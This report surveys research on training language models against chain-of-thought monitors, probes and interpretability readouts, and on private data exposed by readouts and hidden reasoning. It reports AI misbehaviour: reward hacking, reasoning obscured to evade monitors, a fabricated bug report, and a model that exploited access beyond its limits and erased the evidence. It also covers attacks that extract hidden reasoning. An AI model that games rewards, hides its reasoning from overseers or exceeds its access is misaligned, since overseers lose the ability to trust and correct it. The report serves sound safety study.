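The best-known experiment on this problem used written reasoning. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to monitor another's chain of thought and penalised signs of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a task to get a high reward without doing what the designer intended. According to Wong and colleagues' summary, such penalties can fail to stop the cheating and can lead the model to obscure its reasoning. An overseer who relied on the chain of thought could then wrongly conclude that the model had stopped cheating.

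OpenAI gives this risk as the reason for its policy against grading the chain of thought directly. In September 2026, its stated practice was to hide the chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning.

The company has sometimes broken this policy by accident. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. A new automated system found the mistake. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

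Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw an early draft of OpenAI's report and published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood found OpenAI's evidence fairly reassuring. Access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and OpenAI's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

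However, both results are compatible with a rare but important change. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the transcripts these graders read, and the graders lowered the model's score only in those cases. The model could learn to stop mentioning the desire without any visible change in its average monitorability. The reviewer put the chance that the accident had suppressed something like this at about 3%. Such a model would probably still write down a harmful plan while carrying it out, so monitoring would still work, but the developer would have lost an early sign that the model's goals were wrong.

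Anthropic made a similar mistake, exposing chains of thought in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research warns that training on answers alone, or training on text from earlier models, can also affect the chain of thought. Hiding the chain of thought from graders removes one source of pressure on it, but other sources may be larger.

### Fewer alarms can mean two different things

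An example with invented figures shows why a developer might prefer to keep a test out of training. Suppose 20% of training runs produce a misaligned model, and a test catches 80% of these and never flags an aligned one. Out of 1,000 runs, the test rejects 160 misaligned models and passes 840 models, 40 of which (4.8%) are misaligned.

Now suppose the developer trains on the test's output. This halves the share of misaligned models to 10%, but the test then catches only 20% of them. Of 1,000 models, it rejects 20 and passes 980, of which 80, or 8.2%, are misaligned. The training reduced the number of misaligned models, but a model that passes is now more likely to be misaligned than one that passed before.

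In general, the misaligned share of the models that pass is

m(1 − d) / (1 − md)

where m is the share of runs that produce a misaligned model and d is the share of those that the test catches. With m at 10%, training on the test would be worthwhile if d stayed above 55%.

The trouble is that the developer knows neither m nor d. It sees only that the number of alarms has fallen from 160 to 20. It would see exactly the same thing if training had worked much better, cutting the number of misaligned models to 25 without weakening the test:

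| Out of 1,000 runs | Test kept out of training | Trained on the test, which then weakens | Trained on the test, which still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models | 200 | 100 | 25 |
| Alarms | 160 | 20 | 20 |
| Misaligned models that pass | 40 | 80 | 5 |
| Misaligned share of models that pass | 4.8% | 8.2% | 0.5% |

If the test has weakened, a model that passes is 16 times as likely to be misaligned as it would be if the test still worked. To find out whether the test has weakened, the developer needs evidence unaffected by the training, such as a second test that was not used in it.

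### Experiments with probes and judges

Wong and colleagues built the loopholes themselves, so they could label every output and measure how training affected their monitors. They ran each experiment ten times. When they applied a simple penalty from a probe or a language-model judge, most runs still ended in cheating, often in ways that the monitors missed. *The Obfuscation Atlas* also trained models against deception probes in a coding environment, and found that a model could either stay honest or learn to hide its deception.

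A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked during training. The simulated monitors, which made random errors and were 70% or 90% accurate, did as well as or better than real monitors that started out at least as accurate. Four language models judged about equally well before training, but the more capable ones tended to work better during training.

After three training runs against one judge, that judge's accuracy had fallen by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in those runs had fallen by 30% to 34%. Three runs is a small sample, and stronger judges or better prompts might have done better, but a developer can't assume that keeping a test out of training leaves it unaffected.

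A developer can drop a flagged output instead of penalising it, so that the model learns nothing from it. With probes, dropping flagged outputs prevented the drift in the model's activations that penalties caused, though models still learned cheats that the probe could not detect from the start. With judges, dropping them made no difference. Larger penalties suppressed more cheating, but with the heaviest penalties the model gave only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

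Making the problems easier also reduced cheating, and it didn't involve training the model against a monitor. Without monitoring, every run on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easy ones. This makes sense because a model that can solve more of the problems has less to gain from cheating.

Wong and colleagues got mixed but encouraging results when they combined their improvements. In a medical chat task, the flaw was that the model earned some reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The improved probe and judge each reduced this behaviour to the level of a model trained without the flaw. In a task that encouraged the model to pad biographies with invented facts, the improved judge fully suppressed the behaviour, while the improved probe reduced it only slightly. The researchers still conclude that no method fully prevented reward hacking without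 some loss of performance. They studied one small model that wrote no chain of thought. They also knew what the cheating would look like, so a developer looking for an unknown goal would have a harder time.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims, and protected their probes by running them on a separate copy of the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked claims and corrections, using web search for the claims, and the team trained probes to predict Gemini's judgements from activations. Using the probes was about 90 times cheaper for each correction rewarded. During reinforcement learning, the model was trained to retract or correct its doubtful claims, and the probes scored the results from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. Training could not change the frozen copy,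 so the model could raise its score only by writing different text.

The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the model itself becoming more accurate. The rest came from the corrections and from the model seeing them as it continued writing.

The frozen copy is poorly suited to detecting unverbalized reasoning because it processes only what the trained model has written. Its activations cannot show a motive that is absent from that text. Reading the trained model's own activations might show the motive, but training can then change those activations directly.

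A developer can also give a readout to the system that sets the reward, as one piece of evidence among others. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) describes a reward model that received a language model's answer and explanation, along with information about how the model had reached that answer. The added information reduced misleading explanations in two controlled settings, one on social bias and the other on leaked information the model was not supposed to use.

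### The dispute over interpretability in training

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, stated the main objection in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". He argues that developers should train only on a model's final output and use the tools only to detect misbehavior.

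The argument resumed in February 2026, after Goodfire set out its plan to guide training with interpretability. Goodfire wants to predict what a model would learn from training data, then intervene to change what it learns. It compares ordinary training to driving by the rear-view mirror. In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, an online discussion of the plan, one critic replied that training pressure would move into the parts of the model that researchers don't understand. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the plan, but that doesn't show whether the critic is right.

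It is reasonable to at least study such training. Training on final outputs has a similar weakness, because a model that deceives its graders gets the same reward as an honest one. Some of what a developer cares about, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested, may be visible only in its activations. If a probe is initially accurate, most of the outputs it passes are honest, so training should mostly reinforce honesty at first. The experiments by Wong and colleagues suggest that this early advantage often doesn't last, but that the details of the method matter a lot.

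Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models. He thinks training them on interpretability readouts in any straightforward way is almost certainly a very bad idea, unless the tools become good enough that no problematic thought can escape detection. He defends such training for a different kind of system, modelled on the human brain.

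Byrnes argues that people have an innate reward that responds to their beliefs about others. Someone can feel bad on learning that a friend is suffering, even without seeing or hearing the friend. So the brain must be reading something in its own learned model of the world and using the result as a reward, much as a developer might use a probe's output. Using the signal this way does not immediately destroy it because, on Byrnes's account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. The reward changes what a person wants, but beliefs change as the person learns to predict the world, so the reward puts no direct pressure on them to become harder to read.

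A language model has no such separation between beliefs and desires, which limits how far the argument applies to current systems. One reader suggested confining the reward's effect to the parts of a model that hold its desires, but conceded that nobody knows whether such parts exist or how to create them without making the model worse.

A few days later, Byrnes added a correction saying that he had overstated his case, because the design could fail even with the separation. He considered a system that already has two plans for deceiving someone, only one of which sets off the alarm. If it happens to try the other plan and gets away with it, the reward will make that plan more likely in future. He still thinks the design is less obviously doomed than training a language model on readouts, because the reward would not directly create such a plan. He also points out that human compassion, which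 he had used as an example, often fails in practice.

Another reader described a way to avoid the problem by training the model's instructions instead of its weights. An automated process repeatedly rewrites the instructions to improve the model's results, and people then read the final version and accept it, edit it or start again. Nobody scores the instructions for alignment before that review, so the process doesn't favor instructions that hide something. This should work as long as the instructions stay in language that people understand as well as the model does. That may not be true of much more capable models.

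### Counterfactual reflection training

Anthropic has tried changing a model's internal states indirectly, without using any readout as a reward. The method, counterfactual reflection training, teaches a model what to say if someone interrupts it and asks it to reflect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposes it as a test of the idea that a model reasons silently with representations of things it could say. If the idea is right, changing what the model would say about a situation should also change how it thinks and acts there when nobody asks it to reflect.

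The researchers took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments, had Claude Haiku 4.5 start on them, and cut off each attempt at a random turn. In some attempts the model had already done something wrong, and in others it had the chance to. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"

To produce the answers, they showed the same model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, and asked it to write a few paragraphs applying the relevant ones to the task. They removed the principles from the finished examples and trained the model only on the answers. In one example, the model had silenced a failing test by making a function do nothing, and the answer called this deceptive. None of the training examples showed the model going back to do the task honestly.

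The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. The first test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and made one up. The model wrote a short progress report for each, and a language model scored the reports from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training. The second test used 100 role-play scenarios with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, such as telling a legal assistant to exaggerate risks to raise fees. The average deception score, also from 0 to 1, fell from 0.38 to 0.05, almost entirely because the model more often refused the instruction and told the user about it.

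As the trained model read the test prompts, the Jacobian lens returned words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth". The researchers then removed the directions for such words from the model's activations, as in the blackmail experiment. The trained model's score on the fabrication test rose from 0.07 to 0.22, close to its score before training, while the original model's score stayed at 0.25. This is good evidence that the new concepts caused most of the improvement.

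The deception test's results are less clear. Removing the directions raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48. With the directions removed from both models, the trained model was still much more honest than the original, so most of its advantage must have come from something else.

Counterfactual reflection training uses no probe or lens score in the reward, so it avoids the most direct form of the problem, in which training rewards the model for making its activations harder to read. Behaviour that the researchers had not trained directly also improved, which is more convincing than a better score on the trained reflections would have been.

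The method could still make the lens less informative, because it teaches the model to say ethical words. If "honest" appears in the lens after training, the model might be weighing honesty, or it might only have learned to talk about honesty in such situations. With enough training, a model could give excellent reflections that have little influence on its actions. The removal experiment is evidence against this for the fabrication test, but neither test measured whether the lens would still reveal a dishonest plan in the trained model. A developer could check by giving a model a known hidden goal, applying the reflection training, and seeing whether auditors can still find the goal.

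## What sensitive material a readout can contain

An activation can carry anything the model is working with at that moment, including the user's messages, the files an agent has opened and things the model learned in training. A tool built to reveal misaligned reasoning will reveal some of this too. An auditor checking whether a medical assistant is misleading a patient, for example, may also learn the patient's diagnosis.

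A readout can contain personal data, which is the most obvious concern. It can also contain passwords, dangerous knowledge that does not appear in the model's answer, signs of how the developer trained the model, and the model's view of the tests and safeguards applied to it. Most of the evidence on readouts comes from experiments with other aims, and researchers have studied privacy more directly in written reasoning.

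### Users' words and traits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed that NLA descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the conversation word for word. A single description has fewer than 500 tokens, so it can't reproduce a long conversation, but descriptions of many different tokens could together cover much of it.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) measured how much NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, quote the text. On average, a description repeated 2.8 consecutive tokens, or about two words. In a version they built to read the activations of 12 consecutive tokens at once, the average rose to 11.2. Giving an NLA activations from more tokens at once can therefore make it copy more of the user's words.

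A readout can also contain traits the user never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions revealed a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from context. In the language-switching audit of Opus 4.6, a guess about the user's native language led the auditors to the faulty training data, which they would have struggled to find without it.

Bazzani and Mossing tested this more systematically with blog posts by writers in three age groups and English essays by writers with nine native languages. They removed any text that stated or directly implied the writer's age group or native language. They then gave Qwen3-8B either the text or a handful of NLA descriptions of its own activations, and asked it for the writer's age group or native language. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions. Its activations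 evidently contained information about the writer that it could not report reliably from the text.

Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so someone who already has the conversation may learn little more from the readout. The risk is greater when someone obtains the readout without the conversation, for instance if the developer deleted the transcript but kept the audit file.

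Readouts about real people already exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked user conversations for evaluation awareness, including some that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around safeguards. Users who let a company train on their conversations may not expect it to also hold guesses about their age or background.

Those guesses can be wrong, and confabulation can attach a false claim to a real person. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's examples, the original text described a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, but the readout placed it at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. A similar mistake could attribute the wrong employer or illness to a user, and a reader without the original text couldn't check it.

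Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions much more accurate by adding a short final stage of training in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The added accuracy makes a readout more useful both to an overseer and to anyone who steals it. The language model ignored claims it could not check against the text, such as those about the author's intentions, so these may still be inaccurate.

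### Credentials and withheld knowledge

An AI agent often has passwords and access keys in its context so that it can use other services. NLAs seem poorly suited to revealing these, because an access key is usually a long random string and an NLA that copies two or three tokens at a time would return only a fragment of it. The Jacobian lens lists single tokens, so it has a similar limit. Short secrets are easier to reveal, and a description of where an agent found a key could help a thief even without the key itself.

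A readout can contain something a model has learned never to say, as experiments with "taboo" models show. These models play the secret-word guessing game used to test activation oracles. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs to 12 taboo models, built from four base models and three secret words ("moon", "ship" and "snow"). The descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. The three models built on each base were given the same prompt, so the word can't have come from the prompt.

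A readout can contain methods as well as words. When Bazzani and Mossing told Qwen to answer maths problems immediately with just a number, some NLA descriptions mentioned a technique that was plausible for the problem, such as "using Vieta's formula". They judged only plausibility, so Qwen may not have used the technique.

A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon could similarly represent part of the explanation internally, and a readout could contain it. These experiments involve single words and textbook techniques, so they don't show that anyone could assemble working instructions from readouts. A short description seems more likely to reveal one important fact than a whole procedure, but one fact may be all that a knowledgeable person is missing.

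In a more realistic case, from cybersecurity, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised an exploit that gave it more access than it should have had, then removed the evidence. Bazzani and Mossing write that, according to the NLA descriptions, the model cleaned up so that nobody would notice and had designed parts of the exploit to look harmless. An overseer needs this information, but it would also help someone who wanted to know how the exploit escaped notice.

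### Training methods and tests

A readout can reveal what a developer trained a model on. In the audit of the Haiku model with a hidden goal, the NLA sometimes named the invented Oxford study, even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?" A readout of a commercial model might similarly reveal the name of a private dataset or how the company grades answers.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked directly for the effects of training. They took four open models and 20 taboo versions of each, gave the original and taboo versions the same neutral prompts, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and had an NLA describe the difference. For most of the taboo versions, at least some descriptions contained the secret word. The most informative tokens came before the user's message,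 so nobody had to ask a revealing question and the model didn't have to write anything.

A few of these successes are weak evidence, because the NLA mentioned "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" for all the altered models. Further training on activation differences increased the share of descriptions that contained the right word. On seven secret words held out from that training, the share rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

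Broader training goals were harder to identify. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested three models that other researchers had trained on harmful advice about finance, medicine and extreme sports. An AI agent tried to work out what the training had done. Its reports averaged 2.67 out of 5 when it had NLA readouts, 1.80 when it could only question the models, and 3.55 when it had a combination of simpler tools. The NLA descriptions sometimes mentioned the subject of the training in passing, but the agent tended to overlook it among repeated remarks about genre and format.

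To copy this method, a rival would need activations from both versions of a model, and developers of closed models don't normally release either set. The NLA also has to work on the altered model. NLAs built for the original models mostly worked on lightly altered versions, but one failed on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had extensive further training on code.

Readouts can also contain signs that the model suspects a test or is reasoning about how it will be graded. In one blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 did not write that it suspected a test, but an NLA description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". During the training of Opus 4.8, researchers found cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. A developer can use such readouts to make its tests more realistic, but an attacker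 with a large collection of them could learn which features of a request make the model suspicious and avoid them.

### Rebuilding the input from activations

Activations are more sensitive than any description of them. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, exactly recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts of web text from the top-layer activations of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They recovered 97.5% when they let the method consider more candidates. They conclude that these activations are as sensitive as the original text.

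Ten tokens is about seven or eight words, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so these rates may not hold for long conversations with a frontier model. However, Li and colleagues' experiment with rebuilt inputs suggests that the activations of models with 8 billion parameters are revealing too.

A prompt is much harder to recover from the model's answer than from its activations. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) reports that earlier methods could not reliably recover prompts from answers, even for small models. It introduced a better method that recovered 139 tokens of personal information in a demonstration, so answers are not completely safe either. Still, publishing an answer normally reveals far less about the prompt than releasing the activations behind it. If a company deletes a transcript but keeps the activations, the conversation may still be recoverable.

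### Private data in written reasoning

In studies of written reasoning, models include private data in their reasoning even when they don't need to repeat it, and instructions do little to prevent this. These studies can't show how often an NLA or a lens would expose such data.

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models invented user profiles with 26 pieces of information each, such as name, age and health conditions. Each model had to decide whether to share one of these pieces in a situation such as booking a restaurant table. The researchers instructed the models to use placeholders in their reasoning instead of the real values.

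Across the eight models in this comparison, the share of reasoning traces that used at least one piece of private data ranged from 19.10% to 78.02%. The models at the two extremes were both built on Qwen 2.5 32B, so later training can make a large difference. Even the most compliant model, DeepSeek-R1, used a placeholder in only about 5% of its traces. Green and colleagues attribute most of the leaks to simple recall. For example, a model deciding whether to share someone's age tends to write the age down first.

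When Green and colleagues made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the models' answers protected private data better by almost 10 percentage points on average, but private data appeared in their reasoning about 12 percentage points more often. A developer that checked only the answers would conclude that longer reasoning had improved privacy.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, November 2026) found similar leaks in newer models. The models played assistants at organisations such as a hospital, a tax office and a health insurer. Each assistant's instructions contained invented records for three people and a rule against giving one person's data to another. The user then asked for someone else's data in various ways.

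When models finished reasoning within the token limit, the share of replies that exposed a protected record only in the reasoning ranged from 3% for Gemma 4 31B to 49% for Olmo 3.1 32B Think. The Olmo model almost never disclosed a record in its answer, so a user who saw only its answers would have thought it protected records well. A low share can also mean that a model disclosed records in its answers instead. Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, had a share of only 7%, mainly because it disclosed records in 79% of its answers.

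Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly reduce these leaks for any model Otroshi Shahreza tested this way. For the smaller Olmo model, the leak rate rose from 13% to 17%. That model also repeated other people's records in 32% of replies when asked about a form's deadline, a question unrelated to anyone's data.

### Whether cleaning the reasoning blinds the overseer

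Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025), in *SALT*, tried to reduce such leaks by editing activations instead of giving instructions. They compared a model's activations when it was about to leak private data with its activations when it was not, and used the difference to steer it away from leaking. The edit applies to the last token of the prompt, in the final layer, and requires no further training.

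They tested SALT on the same kind of invented profiles as Green and colleagues:

| Model | Reasoning that leaked, before | Reasoning that leaked, after | Answer quality, before | Answer quality, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 72.7% | 59.5% | 0.812 | 0.843 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5% | 31.6% | 0.758 | 0.710 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 7.7% | 5.3% | 0.106 | 0.109 |

These are relative reductions of 18% to 31%, and the largest came from a model that leaked little to begin with and gave very poor answers. QwQ still leaked private data in well over half of its reasoning traces, so SALT reduces leakage but doesn't make the reasoning safe to show to strangers.

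Batra and colleagues measured leakage and answer quality, but not whether a monitor could still detect misbehaviour. Removing private details could hide misbehaviour, because those details are often part of the evidence. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and the model sometimes invented the missing information. One NLA description of its activations referred to "mock license records". With "license records" removed, an overseer would know that something was fake but not what. Similarly, if an agent planned to send a patient's diagnosis to an employer, its reasoning might look like routine office work once the diagnosis and the employer were removed.

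Replacing sensitive details with placeholders would solve part of this problem, since "send the diagnosis to the employer" is alarming even without the name of the illness. A developer could insert the placeholders in a stored copy after the model has finished, without affecting the answer. Changing the reasoning while the model is still using it has a bigger downside. When Green and colleagues forced an agent's reasoning into anonymous form, the agent became less useful.

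Unlike storing a copy with placeholders, SALT changes what the model writes, so the overseer can't tell whether the model has stopped considering the private data or has only stopped mentioning it. Something like the second can happen when developers penalise suspicious reasoning, but SALT doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't teach the model lasting habits of concealment. SALT also leaves the earlier layers' activations for the prompt unchanged, so an NLA reading a middle layer there could still return the private data. Anyone planning to use SALT alongside a monitor could run known violations with and without SALT and compare how many the monitor catches.

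### How much one readout can carry

A less detailed readout can contain less sensitive material, and information theory gives an upper limit on how much information each kind of readout can carry. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, so one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16.6 bits.

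| Readout | Calculation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm that is on or off | log₂ 2 | 1 bit |
| A score stored in 16 bits | 16 | 16 bits |
| Ten different words in no particular order | 10 × 16.6, less 21.8 because the order carries no information | about 144 bits |
| 500 words of text | 500 × 16.6 | about 8,300 bits |
| An activation of 5,000 numbers, 16 bits each | 5,000 × 16 | 80,000 bits |

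The Jacobian lens ranks its words, which raises the limit for ten of them to about 166 bits. By the same reasoning, a 2,000-token conversation contains at most about 33,000 bits, so a single activation could in principle hold all of it. A 500-word description could hold only about a quarter.

Real readouts carry much less information than these limits allow, because words in ordinary prose are far from equally likely and many of the numbers in an activation depend on one another. They can still carry enough to identify their source. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which a tool similar to an NLA wrote descriptions of activations. The descriptions could be used to pick the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, which takes only about 9 bits of information. This suggests that removing names from a description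 may not make it anonymous, since someone who held the activations could match it to its source conversation.

The limits apply to a single readout, and several readouts together can reveal more. A 16-bit score for every token of a 1,000-token reply totals 16,000 bits, nearly twice the limit for a 500-word description. Repeating a query to a probe adds nothing because the score will be the same, but queries about different tokens or traits can each add information. If people were split evenly and independently among three age groups, nine native languages and two genders, knowing all three traits would narrow a million people down to about 18,500. Twenty independent yes-or-no answers could in principle single out one person in a million.

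Even a one-bit answer, yes or no, can be highly sensitive. Otroshi Shahreza asked the models questions such as whether a named person's recorded diagnosis was paranoid schizophrenia. Apertus got 93% of the diagnosis questions right. A filter that looks for names, dates and identity numbers would not have stopped these answers, because "yes" and "no" contain none of them.

A refusal can also reveal information about a diagnosis. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 32B refused to say whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis for 75% of people who had one and 25% of those who did not. The two groups were the same size, so a refusal raised the probability of a diagnosis from 50% to 75%. On average, knowing whether the model refused provided only about 0.19 bits of information about the diagnosis.

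An alarm from a probe can do similar harm, even though it is only a single bit. If an alarm from Anthropic's weapons probe leaked with a user's name, it would identify the user as someone who might have asked for help with a weapon. The alarm would probably be false, because such requests are rare.

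## How outsiders could obtain and use readouts

An outsider who wants a readout can steal a stored one, get one from somebody with access to the tools, or make a new one. What the outsider needs to begin with depends on the route:

| Route | What the attacker must already have | What the attacker can read |
|---|---|---|
| A tool offered to users | An account | Readouts of the attacker's own conversations |
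| Stored logs | Access to the systems of a developer, hosting company or reseller | Whatever the company has kept about its users |
| Shared transcripts | A copy of the file, and a way to read any hidden parts | The conversations in the file |
| A compromised insider or auditor | That person's cooperation, or control of their account | Whatever that person is allowed to see |
| Open weights | The weights, some computing power and the text of a conversation | Readouts of any text the attacker has |

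A developer might offer a readout tool so that customers could check what a model was doing on their behalf. An attacker who signed up would see readouts only of their own conversations, so other users' privacy would be fairly safe. But those readouts could reveal the developer's secrets, such as its hidden instructions to the model or knowledge the model has been trained to withhold.

If a model's weights are open, attackers can build the tools themselves, and a Jacobian lens or a small activation oracle costs little to make. To get the activations from a conversation, they then need only its text, because the model will compute essentially the same activations when given the same text. Anyone who publishes a complete transcript of a conversation with an open model therefore also reveals whatever a tool could read from those activations, such as signs of the user's age or native language.

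An insider or an outside auditor could probably expose the most. Auditors concentrate on conversations that look suspicious, so their files would contain a selection of sensitive ones, with explanations. It is hard to say how likely such exposure is, because there is little public evidence about insiders misusing interpretability tools.

There is more evidence about stored logs, although it concerns users' prompts rather than readouts. Between July and November 2026, HD Moore of the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to AI services. Each contained unique fake credentials and web addresses, so any attempt to use them meant that somebody had seen the prompt. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, Moore found signs of compromise at at least three hosting providers. In the worst case, intruders stole a couple of hundred access keys,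 tested some of them within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. Some resellers could also view and keep customers' prompts through ordinary logging.

Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that somebody opened test links days after Moore sent them, even with a "zero retention" setting that is supposed to prevent storage. The experiment does not show that all providers leak, but a readout stored next to a prompt would be exposed to anyone who could read the prompt. An intruder who controlled a company's servers for an open model might not need stored readouts, because the servers would hold both the weights and the prompts.

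### The August 2026 study of hidden reasoning

The most detailed evidence about shared transcripts comes from written reasoning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide their models' full chains of thought from users. To avoid storing the text themselves, they send it to the user's computer in encrypted blocks, which the user's software returns with later requests. Developers often publish session logs that still contain these blocks.

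In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues reported recovering protected reasoning from models at all three companies, without inside access to the companies' systems or the models' weights. An attacker needed only an ordinary account to recover reasoning from their own sessions. To recover reasoning from someone else's session, they also needed a copy of the log.

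To measure how much private data was exposed, the researchers collected 6,708 public sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, where programmers share code, data and models. They recovered 315,320 blocks of reasoning and had a language model label the private information. Only 0.3% of the blocks contained any, but because a session can have many blocks, 4.9% of the sessions leaked at least one real sensitive item. Sessions from genuine users, rather than benchmark runs, contained 62 API keys (codes that give software access to a service), 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 30 personal email addresses, 130 names and 36 postal addresses.

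Of the 704 items from genuine sessions, 64 (about 9%) did not appear in the visible chat. The model may have introduced them from its memory, or the user may have deleted them from the visible text before sharing the log. A user who deleted them could not see that the encrypted reasoning still contained a copy. Asking an agent to remove private details from a session also repeatedly caused leaks, because the model went back through the history and listed the details in its hidden reasoning.

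These counts depend on the accuracy of the recovered text, which Panfilov and colleagues could not compare with the originals. On 120 programming problems, the length of the recovered text mostly matched the number of reasoning tokens the companies reported, which suggests that little was missing or added. But a matching length doesn't show that a particular password is correct, and the 64 items absent from the chat are the hardest to check. The scan also covered only logs that people had chosen to publish, and the researchers expect private logs to contain more sensitive data.

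The recovered reasoning also showed that the summaries users receive in its place can mislead them. In one case, the summary described a model working through a geometry problem step by step, but in the hidden reasoning the model recognised the problem and stated the answer before doing any working. An overseer who had only the summary would have misunderstood how the model reached its answer. Keeping the reasoning secret therefore has a drawback for honest users, even when it keeps attackers out.

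Panfilov and colleagues told the companies about the problem before publishing, and could no longer carry out the same attacks afterwards. Matthew Green, who writes about cryptography, had already reported a related weakness in May, and by his account the companies did not acknowledge any security implications.

Michael Aciman, a spokesman for Anthropic, said that the research had not obtained the company's encryption keys or personal data from its systems, according to Assodigitale's *Ricercatori estraggono il ragionamento nascosto dei modelli IA*. This is consistent with the study, in which the private data came from files that users had published. Panfilov said that some reasoning could still be extracted and that eliminating the risk would require structural changes. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that the security firm Xint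 used another weakness to recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models despite the August fixes, and that OpenAI closed the gap on October 23.

All of this was written reasoning, not output from an interpretability tool. The research and press coverage of these cases do not mention any leaked readouts. That is only mildly reassuring, because such tools are new and a company that lost readouts might not announce it. If a developer attached encrypted readouts to its logs, users would be no better able to check them for passwords than they were to check the encrypted reasoning.

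### Private data and withheld answers

A thief can use a stolen, working access key within hours, as the intruders tried to do with Moore's fake keys. A readout's prediction of a user's age or illness is less directly useful, but it could help someone choose a target for fraud or blackmail.

Hidden reasoning can also contain dangerous content that the model left out of its answer. When Panfilov and colleagues asked a model a question about car theft, its answer contained only advice to manufacturers on making cars harder to steal, but its hidden reasoning went through the weaknesses that thieves exploit. The example is fairly mild, and the most prominent weakness in it was already well known.

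This kind of exposure is partly a side effect of not penalising models for what they write in their chains of thought. Harmful content stays there, and the developer relies on nobody else being able to read it. A developer that decided not to train on readouts would rely on secrecy in the same way.

### Copying a model's abilities

Rival developers want hidden reasoning for distillation, so that the model they are training can imitate the intermediate steps as well as the final answer.

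Outsiders have tried to get this material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes an effort, begun in July, to extract protected reasoning from its models. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or get direct access to users' stored conversations. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and found related activity among more than 15,000 users. The company attributed a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models.

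OpenAI did not give a success rate. It said the attempts were "not necessarily successful", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. In July, Moonshot had denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Panfilov's team asked several models 90 questions and found that some of Kimi K3's responses closely resembled the hidden reasoning of American models, but Assodigitale points out that this does not prove copying.

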